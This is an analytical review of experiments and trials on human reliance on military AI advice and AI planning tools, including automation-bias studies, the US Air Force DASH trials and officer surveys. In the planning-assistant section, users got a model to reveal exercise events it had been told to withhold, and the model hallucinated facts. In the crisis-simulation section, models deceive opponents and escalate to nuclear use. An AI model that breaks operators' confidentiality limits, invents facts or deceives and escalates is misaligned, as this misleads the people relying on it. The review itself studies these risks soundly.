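
Experiments can measure how often people accept a false identification, because the researcher, unlike an officer in war, knows the right answer and controls when the advice is wrong. Usually, a participant makes a judgement, receives advice, and then keeps or changes the answer. The researcher can score each change as a correction or a new error.

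### The aircraft task

Horowitz and Kahn applied this procedure to aircraft recognition in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024). They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States.

Participants saw an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They could judge by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. Five practice rounds had no time limit, and participants learned immediately whether they were right. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds for each identification, and part of the aircraft was hidden. In the last five rounds, one of the three features was fully hidden.

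After each first answer, a supposed team member offered an identification. The researchers varied three things at random:

- The adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst.
- The adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was "still undergoing testing".
- The advice was right or wrong.

In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and their first answer stood. The advice was right about half the time, however the researchers described the adviser, but participants did not know this. A participant who always followed the advice would have scored no better than chance.

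Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Advice that is right at random contradicts about half of all first answers, however skilled the participant, and people rarely change an answer that an adviser has just confirmed. Participants therefore gave way in almost half of all disagreements. Skilled participants gave way less often. Those who had identified no practice aircraft correctly switched more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect practice score.

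The study is best known for its claim that a little experience of AI can increase over-reliance. Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. The predicted rate of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25 per cent in the middle and fell to 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this curve to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with superficial knowledge of a subject to overestimate their understanding of it.

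The curve counts every switch, including switches from a wrong answer to a right one, so it is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks. A rate of 25 per cent is worse than 16 per cent only if the additional switches are mistakes. The top of the curve is also based on few people, since three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on an index where the highest recorded score was 0.86.

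In a separate analysis that bears more directly on calibrated reliance, Horowitz and Kahn looked at participants who had done poorly in practice and compared switches that corrected an error with switches that introduced one. The share of corrections rose from about 50 per cent among those with the least AI background to nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. This supports the idea that people with more background use advice better, but it does not show that beginners use it worse than people who know nothing about AI.

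### The same task at West Point

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the task to cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They emailed all 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey, in a median time of 12 minutes. They compared these cadets with the 702 participants in the earlier nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

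The measure of automation bias used only the easier rounds with AI advice, because in those rounds participants could check the advice against the visible features.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| "Rejected" correct advice, as the paper counts it | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed wrong advice, adjusted estimate for wrong-advice rounds only | 8.3% | 18.2% |
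| Switched after advice from a well-tested adviser, all rounds | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched after advice from an adviser still in testing, all rounds | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The adjusted estimates, 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, are about twice the raw rates because they count only rounds in which the advice was wrong. The cadets' raw rate of 3.9 per cent divides their 20 errors by all 516 rounds, including the half or so in which the advice was right and nobody could make this error. Dividing by the roughly 258 rounds with wrong advice gives 7.8 per cent for the cadets, and the same step gives about 18 per cent for the public. The statistical model used for the adjusted estimates also allows for differences in AI background, trust in AI, practice accuracy, age and sex. The higher figures are the better measure of how often a person accepts a machine's mistake.

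The gap between the groups is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often after advice from a well-tested adviser as after advice from one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to the cadets (6.5 against 6.1 per cent). Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' behaviour as a sign of "justified confidence", or trust that matches a system's real accuracy. But the well-tested adviser was right no more often than the one still in testing. The cadets could not have known this, and preferring the well-tested adviser was sensible, but they were responding to a label rather than to a difference in accuracy. The same habit would serve them well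 in a headquarters only if systems labelled "well tested" had been tested in conditions like those in the field.

The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how often people switched overall. The text reports 6.5 per cent for cadets and 11.6 per cent for the public, but the descriptive statistics show 14 and 23 per cent. Cadets switched much less than the public in both sets of figures, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than the absolute levels.

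### The count of rejected advice

Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which seems the most troubling result. Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, and that whatever protected the cadets from following bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice. Such aversion can be deadly, and they cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew overrode a correct identification of an airliner in 1988.

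The figure seems to measure something else. The 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds, 1,180 in all, and four-ninths of these, or about 524, should have included AI advice. The reported total of 516 is close to this, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice confirmed the cadet's first answer. About half of the 516 would have included correct advice, so 229 rejections would mean that cadets turned down nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. That is hard to believe, because the cadets had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, and correct advice would usually have matched their own answers.

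The most likely explanation is that the count includes cadets who were right, were told so and kept their answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer. The published figures therefore cannot show how often cadets rejected a correction they needed.

### Possible reasons for the cadets' lower error rate

Cadets were much better at the task itself, correctly identifying 77 per cent of the aircraft in practice, against 52 per cent for the public. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50 per cent, and many members of the public could barely tell the aircraft apart. A person who is guessing has little reason to prefer the guess to advice from a supposedly tested system, so following that advice is not clearly a failure of judgement.

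The cadets' advantage remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice accuracy, although five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. Neither practice accuracy nor AI background predicted who would follow wrong advice, so the results do not directly support the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets, even though they scored higher on a short AI quiz. The reason for their advantage is still unclear. It could be military training, the academy's selection of applicants, the motivation of people who expect to do such work, or nationality, because the public sample came from nine countries.

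The two groups also answered at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had spread widely. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and that the average person still knows little about AI. Their reply is plausible for the recognition task, but less so for people's willingness to defer to something called an "AI algorithm".

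The Defense One headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* goes beyond the evidence. The experiment had no comparison group of cadets without the training, and the advice was a one-line identification, not the chatbot answer the article describes. In the article, Horowitz says the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

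The participants were also cadets in their early twenties, not serving commanders. Nothing was at stake in the survey, and their only reward was a bonus of 0.1 per cent of course points for completing it, however well they did. The experiment measured errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, but not errors of omission, in which the system raises no alert and nobody acts. For example, if software fails to flag a family's arrival at the brickworks, an analyst may never look for a family there.

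### Simulated decisions to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tried to make the stakes feel greater. Before the task, they showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction left by a drone strike. One experiment involved 135 students in a laboratory, and the other involved 423 American adults online.

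In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for about two-thirds of a second each. Every building carried a mark for enemies or civilians. One building then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to say which mark it had carried. A robot that claimed to analyse such images gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot warned that it could be wrong. It did not actually analyse the images, and it disagreed with the participant in half of the rounds regardless of who was right.

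When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases and the online participants in 67.3 per cent. They reversed their decision about whether to kill in 61.9 and 66.7 per cent of cases respectively. The students' first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent in rounds where the robot disagreed. The online participants' accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent.

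Participants were selective about when they deferred. Students who kept their first answer had rated their confidence in it at 66 out of 100 on average, while those who changed it had rated theirs at 49. In both experiments, participants changed "enemy" to "civilian" more readily than the reverse. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online, participants reversed their answer in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a humanlike robot and in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a machine that gave its verdict in a text box.

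Holbrook and colleagues describe this as a strong tendency to overtrust, and argue that people might have noticed something was wrong with a robot that disagreed so often. But this would have been hard to spot, because even a very accurate aid would have disagreed fairly often. If a participant was right 72 per cent of the time and an aid 95 per cent, they would disagree in about 30 per cent of rounds, or three or four times in 12 rounds instead of six. Participants also had no feedback on the robot's accuracy, and most rated it as more capable than themselves.

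People who rated the robot as more intelligent deferred to it more. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* reports that in a civilian study with real and synthetic faces, people with a positive view of AI appeared more likely to be misled by it. In the West Point comparison, however, trust in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. General attitudes toward AI may therefore poorly predict how an individual officer will treat a particular recommendation.

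### Advice on a moral choice

In Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues' *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), 62 American military cadets spent three months working with an adviser in simulated command-and-control exercises. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. Both gave the same help with gathering intelligence, validating targets and analysing threats.

The cadets then faced a hypothetical war in which they had to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians. The first of five options sacrificed all the soldiers, with about 6 million deaths, and the last sacrificed all the civilians, with about 4 million. After the cadets had chosen, their adviser recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths. Thirty of the 62 changed their answer, at almost the same rate whether the adviser was a robot (48.8 per cent) or a human (47.6 per cent).

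The adviser then recommended the opposite, minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again. By the end, about a third of all the cadets had moved towards protecting civilians compared with their first choice, and only one had moved the other way.

Cadets with a robot adviser changed their decisions as often as those with a human one, even though cadets voiced doubts about the robot. One wrote, "He is a computer program and does not know moral correctness." Software may therefore influence even officers who say they distrust it. But every cadet received advice, so some may have changed their decisions simply because they were asked to reconsider. With only 21 cadets in the human-adviser group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference between the two advisers.

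Kahn and colleagues claim to provide "the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population". Tossell and colleagues published their experiment six months earlier, but its dilemma has no right answer, so it cannot show whether anyone relied on advice too much. Older research challenges the claim more strongly, because human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, has examined automation bias for decades. Horowitz and Kahn describe part of that work as limited to aviation and pilots, and cite a 2004 paper by Cummings on decision support in time-critical situations. Kahn and colleagues support their claim with a short literature review, not a systematic search, so it remains unproven. Their comparison of future officers with civilians on an identical task is valuable whether or not it was the first.

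### Realism, time pressure and feedback

The four main experiments test different parts of the problem.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Time pressure | Feedback on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | Identify an aircraft from its features | 7 or 10 seconds for an identification | In practice rounds only |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | The same | The same | The same |
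| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 students and 423 online adults | Remember a mark, then fire or withdraw | Images shown briefly, no limit on deciding | None |
| Tossell and colleagues | 62 cadets | Divide deaths between soldiers and civilians | None reported | None, as there is no right answer |

Tossell and colleagues had the most realistic setting, but their final task was a questionnaire about millions of deaths. Holbrook and colleagues made the stakes vivid but say that their task bears no resemblance to how armed forces detect threats. The task tested memory of a mark that had disappeared, so a participant who doubted the robot could not look again. This may be one reason their participants yielded to the machine more often than those in the aircraft task, where the easier rounds left enough evidence to check its advice. An analyst watching the brickworks can usually replay the video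 if time allows.

Time pressure matters mainly because checking takes time. The aircraft task limits how long participants can look but does not let them wait for a better check. In *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, participants searching an overhead image for a target could take a cue from an automated assistant or wait five seconds for one from a human commander who was always right. This is closer to the choice of a headquarters officer, who can act on a flag now or wait for a linguist to check the intercepted call.

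Users need feedback to learn how good a system is. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes studies in which participants learn the true answer after each decision and trust accurate machines more than inaccurate ones. None of the four main experiments revealed the true answer in the scored rounds, so they measure how people treat an adviser whose record they do not know. This resembles the first days with a new system, and may also resemble longer use in war, when nobody may ever find out what the brickworks contained.

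In the aircraft and missile tasks the errors were random, so even an attentive participant could not have learned when to trust the advice. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* describes a design better suited to measuring calibrated reliance. Its 98 students identified ships through a simulated periscope, with advice that was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. A well-calibrated user would follow the advice in clear weather and ignore it in fog. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes another useful design, in which a program recommending plans for uncrewed vehicles was right either 65 or 90 per cent of the time. Users received a description in words that matched its reliability, so the label was informative,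 unlike the one in the aircraft task.

A fielded system would presumably be right much more often than half the time, which could make its errors harder to catch. An officer who has approved 200 correct files in a row has little reason to study the next one closely. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, in which people made more automation-bias errors with an aid whose accuracy was constantly high than with one whose accuracy varied.

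In all four experiments, participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which probably also kept their reliance on it low. Holbrook and colleagues suggest a period of deliberation before the advice arrives as a possible remedy for overtrust, and these designs already include a version of it. With target-nomination software, by contrast, the reviewer opens a file that already contains the software's conclusion.

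Even the cadets' low error rate would leave many false flags on a long list. In the earlier screening example, software flagged 900 combatants and 4,950 other people. If reviewers kept every true flag and accepted false ones at the cadets' rate of 8.3 per cent, 411 false flags would remain and about 69 per cent of the people on the list would be combatants. At the public's rate of 18.2 per cent, 901 false flags would remain and the share of combatants would fall to half.

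## Trials of tools that generate and compare plans

Trials of planning tools mainly measure how long a plan takes to produce, how officers judge it and how it performs in simulated battles. These measures stand in for ground truth, because a plan can't be marked right or wrong the way an aircraft identification can. Several plans for crossing a river may work, a sound one may fail through bad luck, and nobody finds out how the rejected ones would have gone.

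### From an order to a ranked list

Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, describe the whole sequence in a South Korean design. For a brigade that has orders to cross a river, it would run as follows:

1. A language model reads the written order from the higher headquarters and extracts the task, its purpose and any constraints. It also infers unstated tasks, such as securing the road that leads to the objective.
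2. The software overlays maps of high ground, rivers, roads and weather, and then adds the enemy. Units that sensors have found appear in solid lines. Units whose position the software has inferred from enemy doctrine and terrain appear in dashed lines.
3. It drafts several enemy courses of action and picks the most likely.
4. It combines possible routes, enemy positions and the brigade's own units into candidate plans.
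5. It simulates each candidate against the most likely enemy plan.
6. It compares the candidates by probability of success, estimated losses and reliability, and recommends one.

Assumptions made much earlier, some of them from doctrine, help determine the final list of plans that the commander sees. In Park and colleagues' example, enemy doctrine places artillery behind hills, so the map would show dashed gun symbols behind the hill even if the enemy had hidden the guns in a village. The simulation would learn partly from doctrine and from plans that officers had previously judged best, which would probably favor conventional plans.

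The scoring rule matters as much. Suppose a tool scores each plan by its chance of success in per cent, minus a penalty for each per cent of the brigade expected to be lost.

| Plan | Chance of success | Expected losses | Score with a penalty of 0.25 | Score with a penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross at the bridge tonight | 70% | 20% | 65 | 60 |
| Cross at the ford tonight | 65% | 8% | 63 | 61 |
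| Wait a day for a pontoon bridge | 80% | 6% | 78.5 | 77 |

The bridge ranks above the ford with the smaller penalty and below it with the larger one, although nothing about the river has changed. Waiting a day ranks first with either penalty. But if the language model treats "by dawn" in the order as a fixed limit, the software discards that plan before scoring it. A human planner might have called the higher headquarters to ask whether the dawn deadline mattered.

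Simulating only the most likely enemy plan can also change the ranking. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the enemy instead counterattacks near the bridge, which cuts the chance of success to 20 per cent at the bridge and 60 per cent at the ford. Across both enemy plans, the ford crossing then has the better chance of success, at 63 per cent (0.6 × 65 + 0.4 × 60) compared with 50 per cent for the bridge (0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20). The three criteria that Park and colleagues name for the final comparison do not include harm to civilians, although an earlier step looks for hospitals and cultural sites.

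Some factors resist scoring altogether. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, discusses a formula by the American military historian Trevor Dupuy:

combat power = force strength × environmental and operational factors × combat effectiveness

Combat effectiveness covers leadership, morale, cohesion and other qualities that nobody can measure well. If 1,000 attackers face 800 defenders and everything else is equal, the attackers are stronger by a quarter. If the defenders are 1.3 times as effective, their combat power rises to 1,040, which exceeds the attackers' 1,000. When a tool leaves this factor at 1, its results depend on a guess, not shown to the user, that the two sides are equal in these qualities.

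Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, accepts the use of numbers, citing an analysis of 752 battles that found force ratios and casualty estimates useful. As a warning, he points to the Vietnam War, where the Pentagon measured progress by counting enemy dead. Units inflated the counts to please their superiors, and a later study found that only 2 per cent of American commanders considered the measure effective.

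### COA-GPT and a planning assistant for live use

Goecks and Waytowich of the US Army Research Laboratory introduced language models to this work in 2024 with COA-GPT. The system turned a description of the mission into orders for units in a military version of the computer game StarCraft II, and a person could correct the plan in ordinary language. Its plans did about as well as those from reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, and could do better after human feedback. Those results came from a game, so they did not show whether the plans would help a staff at work.

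*Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025), presented at the military training and simulation conference I/ITSEC, tested the assistant with ten employees of the simulation company CAE, none of whom had military experience. They guarded a simulated sensitive site with a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. Incidents ranged from intruders to false alarms, such as a lost civilian.

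The assistant used three OpenAI models. One drafted a full plan in about two minutes before the exercise began. Whenever the situation changed, a faster model used this plan to suggest a next step within about ten seconds. The third answered questions. The assistant could also draw on US Army training manuals.

Each participant completed four sessions, two with the assistant and two without. A low-demand session had five threats in sequence over ten minutes, and a high-demand session had 14 that could overlap.

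| | Low demand, no assistant | Low demand, assistant | High demand, no assistant | High demand, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Threats resolved | 80.0% | 76.0% | 42.1% | 41.4% |
| Workload (out of 100) | 38.6 | 50.9 | 65.9 | 70.7 |
| Usability (out of 100, higher is better) | 75.0 | 72.0 | 67.0 | 61.5 |

The assistant did not improve any of these results. Under high demand, participants with the assistant investigated about two fewer of the 14 threats, the only statistically significant difference in the table between sessions with and without it. Eye tracking showed that participants spent about 20 per cent of their time looking at the assistant, whose answers came as dense text, and correspondingly less time watching the simulation, which may be why they investigated fewer threats. On average, they asked the assistant only about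 one substantive question per session.

The paper's summary overstates the evidence that the assistant harmed workload and usability. Both measures were worse with the assistant, but neither overall effect was significant, although participants did feel more rushed. The conclusion understates the harm by describing performance as comparable across conditions, despite the drop in investigated threats. Some of the paper's F statistics are also far too small for the significance levels printed beside them, so the direct comparisons between sessions are safer to rely on.

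Trust ratings for the assistant fell from 70.0 under low demand to 52.5 under high demand. An officer might reasonably trust an assistant less when it cannot keep up. The study had no second assistant for comparison, so it shows how trust changed with demand but not whether the ratings were high or low for such a tool.

The researchers read the logs and judged most suggestions credible, but did not score their accuracy. They also found clear hallucinations. The assistant placed the site's main entrance on the north side, where there was water. When a participant asked for more armed units, the assistant said they were available, although its instructions listed only one such unit.

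The planning model also broke an explicit rule. It had received the files that set up the exercise, and the researchers had instructed it not to reveal future events, but some participants got it to list them or say what would happen next. Newer models followed the instruction better. In a real operation, the files would not contain the enemy's plans, but a headquarters could have the same problem with intelligence that only some users are allowed to see.

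The trial tested ten novices on a simple task, so it provides little evidence about trained staffs planning a brigade attack. The assistant also had no information on unit positions, which limited its advice on priorities. The result is most useful as a warning about the demands on users' attention, because even a credible suggestion takes time to read.

### The US Air Force's DASH trials

The US Air Force has tested planning tools with the crews who would use them, in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). It held trials in April, July and September 2025, and a larger one in May 2026. In the July and September trials, six companies and one military software team built tools alongside battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a command post. Canadian and British personnel also took part in September.

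The Air Force claimed a sevenfold gain in speed in the first trial, with no more mistakes than people made. The second, DASH-2, tested one narrow task, matching available weapons and aircraft to a target. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds.

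These figures support very different claims about speed. The software finished its set of plans 120 times as fast, and Breaking Defense calculated that it was 400 times as fast per plan. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that the trial's director, Colonel John Ohlund, spoke of recommendations coming 16 times as fast. A speed claim means little unless readers know whether the timing stops at the first plan, at the full set or when a person has checked the result.

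Checking the tools' solutions could take most of the planning time. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent ten seconds on each of the roughly 300 solutions to a single problem would need about 50 minutes. The tools ranked their solutions, so the officer would read the top few and rely on the ranking to rule out the rest.

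According to the official account, the software was about as accurate as people. But Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, told reporters that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, is a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud. Such a plan looks normal, and only someone who knows both the weapon and the forecast would reject it. Claude blamed this on developers having just two weeks to build the tools.

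The two accounts can both be true, because matching people's accuracy is a low standard if people do badly, as they did in the third trial, DASH-3. DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, an article from the US military's media service, reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action and that evaluators considered 48 per cent of them viable and tactically valid. The best software reached 97 per cent. In under a minute, tools produced plans that covered matters such as fuel, timing, routes and risk.

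The comparison favoured the software in several ways. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same roughly 20 pages of guidance and weapon data, but the company behind the best tool had cleaned the spreadsheets and converted the text into a form its software could use, and the reported planning time apparently excludes that work.

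The 97 per cent figure is also for the best tool alone, while the 48 per cent figure covers all the human plans. A fairer comparison would be between the best tool and the best crew, or between the average tool and the average crew.

Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations in DASH-3, but a plan can be unworkable without containing an invented fact, as with the infrared weapon. The simulation did not fully include weather. Organisers introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed, so DASH-3 was a limited test of whether developers had fixed the earlier weakness.

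The Air Force ran the trial, evaluated the plans and announced the results, so the scoring was not independent. Its article on DASH-3 omits the number of plans, the criteria for calling one viable, and whether evaluators knew which plans came from software. The CADET experiment was stronger on this last point because its grading was blind.

The headline figures also describe the software's output, which a crew would work on before it reached a commander. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. The time a crew needs to complete the remaining 20 per cent is therefore part of the total planning time. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

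In the May 2026 trial, called MASH, one tool identified what the crew had to deal with, another matched it with available forces and a third generated courses of action. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the tools. According to Ekonomim's *Savaş alanında kararları yapay zeka mı verecek?*, a Turkish news report, about 100 personnel took part, including members of the US Space Force.

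Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026) that early trends resembled the previous gains in speed, but that analysis was still under way. Captain Adam Sochia said his team could now complete five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. The team had also had another week of practice, so the tools may not explain the whole gain. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, which may describe the same event, mentions workload data but gives no figures for speed or plan quality.

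### Language models in simulated crises

Other researchers have tested how language models make decisions for whole countries. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had a language model play the leaders of eight fictional countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The researchers scored each kind of action for severity, so the amount of escalation they measured depends partly on those scores.

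*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared teams drawn from 214 national security experts with teams simulated by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The people and models broadly agreed but differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A real staff with a committed pacifist would presumably argue more, and prompting such argument is one of the main uses of a wargame.

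Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google against one another as leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. The models were more sophisticated players than earlier ones but no more restrained. They tried to deceive their opponents and reasoned about what the other side believed. They also readily crossed the nuclear threshold, though all-out strategic attack was rare. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw.

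Such games are easy to repeat, so researchers can use them to detect a tendency to escalate before anyone consults a model in a real crisis. They can also test whether a small change in the scenario or the instructions reverses the model's choice. The games reveal much less about combat staff work, in which a brigade staff has to find enough fuel, bridges and hours of darkness for an operation rather than pick a president's action from a menu. The models in these studies also played the leaders instead of advising them, so no officer had the chance to reject a bad recommendation. Testing them as advisers would require giving some human teams a model to consult and comparing their decisions with those of teams without one.

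Park and colleagues cite simulated crises as a sign that language models may become important in military wargaming and decision support. Fluent strategic reasoning in a game is weak evidence for that, because a model that reasons fluently may still be unable to calculate whether a battalion will reach a ford before dawn.

### Designs that await a trial

Park and colleagues propose their own system and illustrate it with a simplified battalion operation. They state that current AI can generate all possible courses of action if it has data on routes, enemy positions and friendly forces. DASH-2 is a reason to be cautious about that claim, because its tools had a much narrower task and still missed the effect of cloud on a weapon. The proposed system would explain how each predicted outcome arose and at which phase a plan gains or loses its advantage, which would help a commander find such an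 error.

*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) outlines a system for Brazil's armed forces that is also still conceptual. A coordinating program would split an officer's request among specialised programs, each with access to limited data. One might compare the two sides' capabilities while another looked for supply routes. A person would have to approve any recommendation that would affect weapons or operations before it took effect, and the system could not carry out an attack by itself.

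Braga and colleagues propose testing a prototype in a simulated joint exercise, partly by measuring how closely its recommendations match courses of action defined by experts. Many bad plans would score poorly on this measure, but so would a sound plan that the experts had not considered. The researchers would also record how often people overrode the system and how long approval took, which would fill a gap in the DASH results.

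## Surveys and interviews with military personnel

Whether a headquarters uses a planning tool depends partly on what its officers think of it. Surveys and interviews record what officers hope for, what worries them and what they would refuse. Few of these studies cover AI-DSS specifically, and most cover AI or AI-enabled weapons in general, which limits how far their results apply to software that advises a commander.

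### Finnish officers on orders and the shared picture

Turunen and Keinonen, in *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 conference paper from the Finnish National Defence University, surveyed students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025. The 134 respondents, 69 per cent of those invited, came from all branches of the Finnish Defence Forces and from the Border Guard. They rated six statements on a scale from 1 ("fully disagree") to 5 ("fully agree"), and about 68 per cent of them added written comments. Three statements concerned AI:

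- Advanced AI "could independently manage precisely defined and limited military operations", including giving orders to soldiers.
- The use of AI "should be limited to routine data collection and monitoring tasks".
- "I could directly rely on the common operational picture generated by an AI system" in operations across several domains, such as land, air and cyberspace. (A common operational picture is a shared display of the situation.)

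Turunen and Keinonen framed the questions on the assumption that the law allowed each use and that other NATO members had approved something similar. This removed two common reasons for objecting.

The officers surveyed strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks, provided that people stayed involved. Many wrote that a machine should not make decisions that affect human lives, and that a person must answer for any use of lethal force. Some would accept an order from software when there was practically no alternative. Others would let AI command autonomous systems but not people. Respondents thought it realistic for AI to model options and risks and to support decisions.

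On the second statement, several officers said that limiting AI to routine tasks would deliberately weaken their own forces. They preferred to set limits case by case, according to a system's reliability, security and usability. Those who favoured the limit cited the current state of AI and people's capacity for innovative thought. In autumn 2025 the answers shifted markedly, and most respondents favoured using AI as widely as possible, arguing that restraint would give the adversary the advantage. The two surveys presumably reached different students, so the shift may partly reflect who was on the course.

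Many officers said they would rely on an AI-generated picture of the situation only if developers had tested the system sufficiently and shown in practice that it was reliable, and if users understood how it worked. Some expected such a picture to contain fewer mistakes than one made by a single person. Others did not trust it yet but thought they might later.

The condition that people stay involved appears only in the voluntary comments, not in the three statements, so the ratings cannot show how many officers hold this view or how much involvement they want. Turunen and Keinonen summarise the view as "human on the loop", which usually means that a person supervises a system and can intervene. Some comments went further and asked that people always have the last word, which is closer to "human in the loop". For a strike on the brickworks, "on the loop" could mean that the fire order goes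 out unless an officer stops it, and "in the loop" that the order waits for an officer's approval.

The first statement is also ambiguous, because "could" may refer to what AI will be able to do or to what armies should allow. It also allows only one answer about two uses of AI, though an officer might accept software that manages an operation but reject software that gives orders to soldiers.

In a smaller Finnish study, *Perceptions of Emerging and Disruptive Technologies, 21st-Century skills, and Their Learning Methods*, Mononen and Pulkka asked how useful officers expected various technologies to be. They gave a questionnaire to 48 officers on the same course and interviewed seven research staff. Participants rated AI the most useful of the emerging technologies on NATO's list. The comments on the operational picture show that officers can still hesitate to rely on a technology they expect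 to be very useful.

### American officers' ratings of imaginary systems

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied which features of an AI system make officers trust it. In October 2023 he surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which teach senior officers. Most were between 36 and 55, and most were majors, lieutenant colonels, colonels or their naval equivalents. He describes the sample as small and elite, but representative of officers at these colleges.

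The survey was a conjoint experiment, in which each respondent rates a series of imaginary systems whose features the researcher sets at random and independently of one another. On average, fully autonomous and human-supervised systems therefore have the same mix of accuracy, purpose and other features, so a difference in their average ratings shows the effect of autonomy alone.

Lushenko varied nine features: platform, purpose, precision, degree of autonomy, number of civilian casualties, number of soldiers saved, contribution to the mission, regulation and the other countries using the system. Officers read that US Army forces in a large war had adopted "a new AI-enabled military technology against a peer adversary". They rated nine versions from 1 ("strong distrust") to 5 ("strong trust"), and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows some of the main effects,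 and its last column converts them back to the 1-to-5 scale.

| Change in the imaginary system | Effect on trust (0 to 1) | Points on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| From 0–2 civilian casualties to the highest number | −0.31 | −1.2 |
| From moderate to maximum precision | +0.11 | +0.4 |
| From no regulation to international regulation | +0.09 | +0.4 |
| From shared human and machine control to full autonomy | −0.09 | −0.4 |
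| From strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 | +0.3 |
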